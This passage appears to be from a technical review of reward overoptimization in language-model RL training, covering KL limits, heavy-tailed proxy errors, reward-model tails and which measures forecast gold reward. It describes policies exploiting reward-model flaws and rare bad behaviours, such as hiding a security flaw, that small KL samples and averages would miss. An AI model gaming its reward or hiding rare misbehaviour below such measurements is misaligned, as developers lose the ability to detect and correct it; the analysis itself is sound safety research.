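If an output has a surprisal of 1,000 nats under the reference policy and the new policy produces it one time in a hundred, the KL is 9.9 nats. Best-of-60,000 sampling has about the same KL on long answers, but it makes no output more than 60,000 times as probable as before, so it would almost never produce this one.

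The same calculation applies to a category of behaviour, such as hiding a security flaw in a program, if S is the surprisal of the whole category and the policy keeps the same relative probabilities within it as the reference policy.

| How often the policy does it | Behaviour seen once in a million reference outputs | One ordinary 200-token answer (140 nats) | One output with a surprisal of 1,000 nats |
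|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 13.8 | 140 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 1.3 | 9.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.013 | 0.10 |

The last three columns give KL in nats. At 0.0004 nats, a policy shows the bad behaviour 100 times as often as the reference. Such a policy would produce it 100,000 times in a billion answers, but a sample of 256 answers used to estimate the KL would very probably contain no example.

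Average gold reward would hardly change either. If 1% of outputs are disastrous and each scores ten standard deviations below average, the average falls by 0.1 standard deviations. The fitted curves describe averages, so they can't forecast this kind of failure at any KL.

Training favors such outputs only if the proxy rewards them. An output that appears 1% of the time must score about 100 standard deviations above average to raise the average proxy reward by one standard deviation. Scores that high are practically impossible under a normal distribution, but not under a heavy-tailed one.

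### Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error. It proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any average proxy reward and any KL above zero, however small, some policy reaches that average at that KL. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

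The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, while keeping the relative probabilities of outputs within each group, above and below t, unchanged. Outputs above the threshold score at least t, so the average rises by about c or more. The KL is at most about c/t times the surprisal of exceeding t. For a heavy-tailed distribution, that surprisal grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t increases.

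For a worked case, suppose the proxy reward exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for every x above 1. Its standard deviation is 0.87. With c = 10, the average gain is about 15 at every high threshold:

- At t = 1,000, the policy exceeds the threshold 1% of the time instead of once in a billion, and its KL is 0.15 nats.
- At t = 1 million, it does so once in 100,000 outputs instead of once in 10¹⁸, and its KL is 0.0003 nats.

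A KL penalty would not prevent this gain of 15, because with a weight of 0.1 it would subtract only 0.00003. With normally distributed rewards, a gain of this size would take at least 150 nats.

Gold reward hardly changes. If its own tails are normal, a KL of 0.0003 nats can change its average by at most 0.024 standard deviations in either direction. The "catastrophe" in the title of *Catastrophic Goodhart* therefore means that optimization achieves nothing, not that the policy becomes much worse than the reference on average. On the reward curves, the policy is practically at break-even with almost no KL.

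These low-KL policies exist, but a training run may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL are more likely to both grow without limit, which might allow gold reward to grow too. They are more pessimistic about runs that hold KL at a fixed value. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme the exploits are. More extreme exploits use more KL, so at fixed KL the policy must either exploit less often or give up quality. Once most of the proxy reward comes from exploits, giving up quality loses a smaller share of that reward.

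Heavy-tailed errors also defeat rewind-and-repeat. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of gold reward and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average gold reward of answers above a proxy threshold returns to the reference's level as the threshold rises. For example, let gold reward be normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and let the error have the distribution from the worked case:

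| Proxy threshold | KL in nats | Average gold reward of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.03 |

Many of the answers accepted at low thresholds are good ones with ordinary errors, but at high thresholds nearly every accepted answer passes because of a huge error and has a gold reward no better than average. This gold reward curve never falls below zero, unlike the fitted best-of-n curve.

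### How finite outputs change the result

With finitely many outputs, rewards have a highest value and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. If the rewards span a range of width B and the KL divergence is K, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to B√(K/2), which goes to zero as K does. For a pass/fail reward, B is 1, so at 0.0003 nats the average can rise by at most about 0.012.

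A reward model usually has no built-in limit on its scores, so B may be very large. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. There are enough possible outputs for a reward to meet this definition. The event with probability 10⁻¹⁸ in the worked case has a surprisal of 41 nats, less than a third of the surprisal of one ordinary 200-token answer in the earlier illustration. The size of the error seems implausible, however, because the proxy would have to overrate some answers by more than a million standard deviations.

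Developers can rule out such errors by clipping the reward to a fixed range, but this can misstate the goal when outcomes really can be extremely good or bad. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its reward ignores everything beyond a certain profit or loss, the agent has no reason to keep a loss from growing past that limit.

### Tails in real reward models

The available tests mostly suggest light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Samples of this size rarely include events much rarer than one in 30,000, or about 10 nats of surprisal,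 so they can't show what the tail looks like at 40 nats.

Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a surprisal of about 1,340 nats under the Llama model. A policy that outputs this sequence 1% of the time has a KL of 13.3 nats, but its average reward rises by less than 0.03. Selecting the highest-scoring ordinary answers would raise the average far more at the same KL. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so stronger methods might still find extreme scores.

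More recent work is consistent with this, though it adds little independent evidence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. Its experiments create heavy-tailed rewards as a stress test. Aouad and colleagues plotted gold scores for four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side.

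The term "heavy tail" can also mislead. In *Best-of-Tails* (2026), rewards can't exceed 1, and a heavy tail means that many answers score close to that maximum. A high score then takes little KL because high-scoring answers are already common, as they are on an easy task, and it needn't involve extreme errors.

If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded gold reward, gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They suggest that in practice the errors depend on the gold reward, perhaps because outputs the proxy overrates tend to have features people dislike. They also don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

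In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the proxy's errors depend on gold reward but are not biased. Gold reward is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The proxy is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean, and has normal errors with a standard deviation of two for the rest. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from the middle group, whose gold reward can't exceed 1. The average gold reward approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because outputs at the top of that group need the smallest error to pass a high threshold. The correction doesn't change their point that further optimization keeps raising the proxy score while gold reward levels off.

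## Which measure should forecasts of very long runs use?

For a single training method, steps or compute are the best basis for a forecast, because they keep growing when the policy nears a limit on KL. But the published compute curves can only rise, so they can't forecast overoptimization. Compute also grows even if the policy has stopped changing, so a forecast needs a second measure to detect whether the policy is still changing. The distance between successive policies measures this better than KL from the reference does.

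### Why KL is uninformative near a limit

A curve of gold reward against KL gives the reward at a given KL. To forecast the reward at step 10,000, one must also predict the KL at that step. Near a limit, this prediction is easy but useless, because the KL barely changes. In the earlier example with two answers about the sky, the KL rose only from 2.22 to 2.29 nats while training time went from 9 to 77 units, so both times fall at almost the same point on the horizontal axis.

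A policy can even replace all its outputs with hardly any change in KL. Suppose it shifts from always giving answer A to always giving answer B, and both answers have a surprisal of 140 nats. Its KL is 140 nats at the start and end, and 140 − log 2, or 139.3 nats, halfway through, when it gives each answer half the time. If B exploits a flaw in the reward model and A doesn't, gold reward may collapse during the shift, even though the curve assigns the same value to both policies.

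A replacement for KL should pass four tests:

- It keeps moving for as long as training changes the policy.
- It has no end point, or one that is known in advance.
- Developers can measure it during a run.
- Equal values mean similar amounts of optimization under different methods.

### Proxy reward

Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning look more alike when one plots gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger gain in proxy reward at first to match the gold reward of best-of-n sampling, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

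Their model with normally distributed gold reward and noise suggests why the curves are similar. In that model, an output's expected gold reward above the average is its proxy reward above the average multiplied by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, outputs that score two points above average on the proxy score, on average, one point above average on gold. This holds for any method that selects outputs by their proxy score alone. Reinforcement learning can also change features that don't affect the proxy score, so the relation may not hold exactly for it.

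Proxy reward is easy to measure but was hard to forecast in the earlier fits, even though it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. It cannot exceed the highest score of any possible output, which nobody knows for a learned reward model. With a pass/fail reward the maximum is 1, but a policy that always passes can keep drifting from the reference policy without any change in its score. Each reward model also has its own scale, so comparing scores across models takes extra work. Gao and colleagues recentred all the scores and recalibrated the proxies on a validation set.

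### Steps and compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the share of problems a model solves, R, as a function of training compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the level at which the curve flattens. C_mid is the compute at which half the total gain has occurred, and B sets the steepness. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic compute axis.

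The largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the model was tested on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection, with 16 answers to each. A sigmoid fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a final pass rate of 0.645, and the run followed the predicted curve up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law, A − D/C^B, fitted to the same data gave a perfect final pass rate of 1.0. When the fit began at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the power law's forecast dropped to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645.

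This is good evidence that the pass rate levels off, but it is a weaker test of the formula than the doubling of compute suggests. With the fitted values C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70, the curve reaches 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The formula therefore predicts that the pass rate will rise by at most 0.03 over the second half of the run, even if the model's initial pass rate was zero. Khatri and colleagues estimate an error margin of 0.02 for the final level, based on three repeated runs of a smaller experiment. Another formula that flattened at about the same level would probably have passed this test too.

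*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compares this sigmoid with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. It fits both to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then extends the runs to step 350, which nearly doubles the compute. Up to step 200, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning benchmarks than for mathematics.

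The paper also explains the similar fits theoretically. Under its assumptions, both formulas approximate the same learning process over a limited range, so we can't tell from a good fit to early data which one will hold later. The straight line must eventually fail, because it would predict accuracy above 100%.

For overoptimization, the more serious problem is that both formulas only rise. They describe runs in which a program checks the answers, so the measured reward has little room to diverge from the intended one. Even so, Khatri and colleagues saw a mild divergence in runs with small batches, where the pass rate on held-out problems kept improving while scores on other benchmarks stagnated.

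A compute curve also applies to only one training recipe. Computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted final level from 0.52 to 0.61. A GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more answers hit the length limit. A smooth curve fitted before that point would not have predicted the instability.

GPU-hours also measure hardware use rather than change in the policy. When Khatri and colleagues overlapped answer generation with training, the run needed fewer GPU-hours to approach a similar final level, mainly because the hardware was idle less. Counting steps avoids this problem but ignores how much each step changes the policy. In the low-learning-rate runs of *Closing the Loop*, the KL stayed near 0.0002 through hundreds of steps. Neither GPU-hours nor step counts allow a fair comparison with best-of-n sampling, which uses additional compute for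 every new prompt.

### Policy entropy

Unlike compute, policy entropy has a known end point at zero. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted accuracy R to the average entropy per token H:

R = −a · exp(H) + b.

Under the law, accuracy is linear in exp(H), the branching factor that Yang and colleagues measured. Accuracy reaches its maximum, b − a, at zero entropy, where the branching factor is 1.

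Two measurements are enough for a forecast. Suppose a model scores 20% at an entropy of 0.7 nats per token and 40% at 0.3. Then a is 0.30 and b is 0.81, and accuracy can't exceed about 51% however long training continues.

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems, without a penalty on entropy or KL. The two coefficients closely fit the more than 200 data points from each run. But entropy changed very little late in training. Averaged over the 11 models, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800 these figures had reached 94% and 93%, so the last two thirds of training produced only 6% of the fall in entropy. Late entropy values are therefore crowded together, which is the same problem that makes KL uninformative near its limit.

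The law also fails when developers control the entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value. After an early drop, entropy recovered and fluctuated around that value. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition kept rising and passed that of the run without the bonus, whereas the law would have predicted no lasting gain. This shows that a policy can gain accuracy without giving up entropy, but it doesn't refute the fits of Cui and colleagues, who restrict the law to runs without such intervention.

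Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The law implies a strong negative correlation on all of them. The correlation was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, but +0.63 on instruction following and +0.42 on the 2024 AIME. The other four were between −0.15 and 0.09.

Two runs can also have nearly the same entropy and very different results. Khatri and colleagues compared batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. Entropy followed nearly the same path in both runs, but the run with the larger batch scored much higher on other benchmarks throughout. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, describes a run whose entropy stayed up while its accuracy repeatedly rose and fell.

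Developers can make entropy rise and fall repeatedly by adjusting the clipping thresholds. Chen and colleagues tested a schedule that raises entropy when it has fallen to a fifth of its starting value and lowers it when it exceeds an upper limit that declines over the run. The policy then passes through the same entropy several times, at different stages of training. A curve that predicts accuracy from entropy alone would predict the same accuracy each time.

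### Rescaled KL and chi-squared divergence

Dividing KL by the number of tokens makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but the result still cannot exceed log(1/p_min). KL per token can also fall while KL per output rises, if answers grow longer.

KL as a share of its ceiling has a known end point of 1, but the result depends on which ceiling one uses. A policy that has collapsed onto one ordinary 200-token answer, at 140 nats, has reached only 2.3% of the illustrative ceiling of 6,000 nats. A more useful denominator is the average surprisal of the policy's own outputs under the reference. Because KL is that surprisal minus policy entropy, the share is

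KL / surprisal = 1 − policy entropy / surprisal.

The share of the average surprisal under the reference policy that is KL is 0 for the reference policy and 1 for any policy that always gives the same output. If the KL is 100 nats and the average surprisal is 140, the share is 0.71, and the KL can rise by at most 40 more nats unless the policy moves to outputs that are less likely under the reference policy. The share is a good check on a KL forecast, and both terms come from the same samples. But it doesn't distinguish a policy that has collapsed to an excellent answer from one that has collapsed to a terrible answer.

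Chi-squared divergence uses the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = (average over y from π of π(y)/π₀(y)) − 1.

Chi-squared divergence gives much more weight than KL to large increases in the probability of rare outputs. Suppose a policy behaves like the reference except that once in 10,000 outputs it gives one particular answer with a surprisal of 140 nats under the reference. Its KL is 0.013 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is above 10⁵².

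This sensitivity gives a stronger limit on reward gains. If reward has a standard deviation of σ under the reference, the average reward can change by at most σ√χ², whether or not reward is normally distributed. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed proxy errors, a policy could raise the average proxy reward by 15 at a KL of nearly zero. The same gain requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300, so a limit on chi-squared can block exploits that a limit on KL would allow.

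Chi-squared works less well as the axis of a forecast. For a policy that always gives one output, log(1 + χ²) equals that output's surprisal, so chi-squared on a logarithmic scale has the same ceiling as KL. Chi-squared is also hard to estimate, because a few very rare outputs can determine the average. A sample of 256 answers would almost certainly miss the one-in-10,000 answer and give an estimate near zero.

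If no output is much more likely than under the reference policy, chi-squared adds little information beyond KL. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) bounds chi-squared by the KL times a factor that depends on the largest probability ratio. For a largest ratio of 64, this factor is about 20. Best-of-64 sampling, whose ratio never exceeds 64, has a KL of at most 3.2 nats, so its chi-squared divergence is at most about 62. If outputs never repeat, the exact value is 31.

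### Path length

Path length is the sum of the distances between successive policies, where each distance is again the square root of a KL divergence. It keeps growing as the policy changes, even if the policy reverses course and ends up back at the reference.

Suppose the reference policy flatters users 10% of the time. Developers train it until it flatters them 99.9% of the time, then change the reward model and train it back to 10%. The first stage has a KL of 2.29 nats from the reference and a distance (the square root of KL) of 1.51. The second stage has a KL of 5.89 nats from the flattering policy and a distance of 2.43. After ten such cycles, the distances add up to a path length of 39, but the policy's KL from the reference is zero.

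Path length has no upper limit, and it stops growing if the policy stops changing. Developers can estimate each distance by sampling from one saved checkpoint and scoring those outputs with the previous one. But the result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. If developers saved the policy only when it returned to its starting point, they would measure a path length of zero. With very fine spacing, random jitter adds up. For example, 10,000 steps of 0.0001 nats each give a path length of 100, even if the steps cancel out and the policy ends where it started.

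A long path also doesn't mean that reward has changed, because a policy can pass through many equally good wordings. Path length is therefore better for showing whether a policy is still changing than for predicting its gold reward.

### Training in rounds

Gao and colleagues assume that distances add across rounds in their formula for retraining the reward model over k rounds, d(α − β log d + β log k). Retraining therefore adds β·d·log k to the reward from a single run over the same distance. With β = 0.15 and d = 10, four rounds add 2.1 standard deviations of gold reward. The α term is unchanged, so retraining doesn't recover the reward lost by selecting for noise.

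At a fixed d, the formula gives unlimited gold reward as k grows. This impossible result arises because the reinforcement learning formula has infinite slope at zero, where each new round starts.

The assumption that distances add holds exactly in one simple case. Suppose rewards are normally distributed under the reference with variance 1, and training multiplies each output's probability by exp(4r) in the first round and by exp(6r) in the second, where r is the reward. The rounds cover distances of 2.83 and 4.24. The total multiplier is exp(10r), which puts the final policy at a distance of 7.07 from the reference, the sum of the two rounds' distances.

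The distances covered in each round can't keep adding up forever, because the set of outputs is finite. If every round covers a distance of 3, adding the distances and squaring the total puts the policy at 144 nats after four rounds and 6,084 after 26. A policy that stays with ordinary 200-token answers can't go much beyond 140 nats, and no policy can exceed the illustrative ceiling of 6,000. Later rounds may each still cover a distance of 3, but they must partly retrace or bend the path instead of extending it.

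The total distance can also be larger than the sum of the distances for each round. Suppose an answer has a surprisal of 140 nats. In the first round, the policy learns to give this answer 1% of the time, at a KL of 1.34 nats and a distance of 1.16. In the second round, it learns to always give this answer, at a KL of log 100 from the previous policy and a distance of 2.15. The distances add up to 3.3, but the final policy is 11.8 from the original reference. Adding distances would therefore put its KL at 11 nats instead of 140.

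### Resetting the reference

Developers can also change the reference policy from which they measure KL. Khatri and colleagues list policy resetting, along with a KL penalty and entropy controls, among the methods that kept ProRL stable. ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps, using about 16,000 GPU-hours.

If a reset makes the current policy the new reference, the reported KL drops to zero although the policy hasn't changed. Write π₀ for the original reference, π₁ for the policy at the reset and π₂ for the final policy. Then

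KL(π₂ ‖ π₀) = KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) + average over y from π₂ of log(π₁(y)/π₀(y)).

A chart of KL after the reset shows only the first term on the right. In the two-round example, that term is 4.6 nats and the other is 135.4 nats. Developers who want the total should keep the original model and score the final policy's outputs with it.

Resets also weaken a KL penalty. With penalty weight λ and reward r, the best policy in the first stage is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/λ). If training reaches this policy and the second stage uses it as the reference, with the same reward and weight, the new optimum is proportional to π₀ · exp(2r/λ). After ten such stages, a weight of 0.1 gives the same optimum as a weight of 0.01 without resets.

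The original ceiling still applies to the KL divergence from the original reference. But each new reference has its own ceiling, which may be higher because a trained policy often assigns extremely low probability to outputs that training steered it away from. The sum of the KL values from successive stages therefore has no limit.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Keeps moving while the policy changes | End point | Ease of measurement | Comparable across methods |
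|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL per output | Not always | Finite, but hard to locate | Noisy for long outputs | No |
| Proxy reward | Not always | Highest possible score, often unknown | Easy | Better than KL, for one reward model |
| Steps or compute | Yes, but also when the policy is static | None | Exact | No |
| Policy entropy | Very little near zero | Zero | Easy per token | No |
| KL per token | Not always | log(1/p_min) | Less noisy than KL per output | No |
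| KL as a share of average surprisal | Not after collapse | 1 | Similar to KL per output | Only for closeness to collapse |
| Chi-squared divergence | Not always | Same as KL, on a log scale | Very hard at large distances | Unclear |
| Path length | Yes, if checkpoints are close enough | None | Depends on checkpoint spacing | Only for methods that train in steps |

### Two forecasts for one run

Suppose a developer trains a policy against a reward model and measures its gold reward at regular checkpoints. The KL grows with the square of the number of steps, and gold reward peaks at step 1,000, when the KL is 50 nats. The developer fits the reinforcement learning formula to data from the first 1,500 steps.

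As long as KL grows quadratically with the number of steps, its square root, d, is proportional to the number of steps. The formula therefore fits equally well with steps in place of d, and we can't tell from the data which version is right. After step 1,500, KL grows more slowly, and the policy settles on one ordinary 200-token answer to each prompt.

| Step | KL in nats | Forecast from steps | Forecast from KL |
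|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,500 | 112.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 3,000 | 135 | −0.30 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 140 | −13 | 0.81 |

At step 10,000, the forecast in steps predicts a loss 13 times as large as the best gain in gold reward, while the forecast in KL predicts that the policy keeps 81% of that gain. A compute sigmoid fitted to the first 1,000 steps would predict that gold reward never falls.

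If the policy has stopped changing, its gold reward has too, so the forecast from steps must be wrong. If the policy instead keeps moving between answers with similar surprisal, the KL stays near 140 nats and the KL forecast near 0.81, whatever happens to gold reward. The developer can tell these cases apart by measuring the distances between successive checkpoints after step 3,000. If the distances are close to zero, the developer can measure gold reward once instead of relying on either forecast. Otherwise, the developer has to keep measuring it as training continues.
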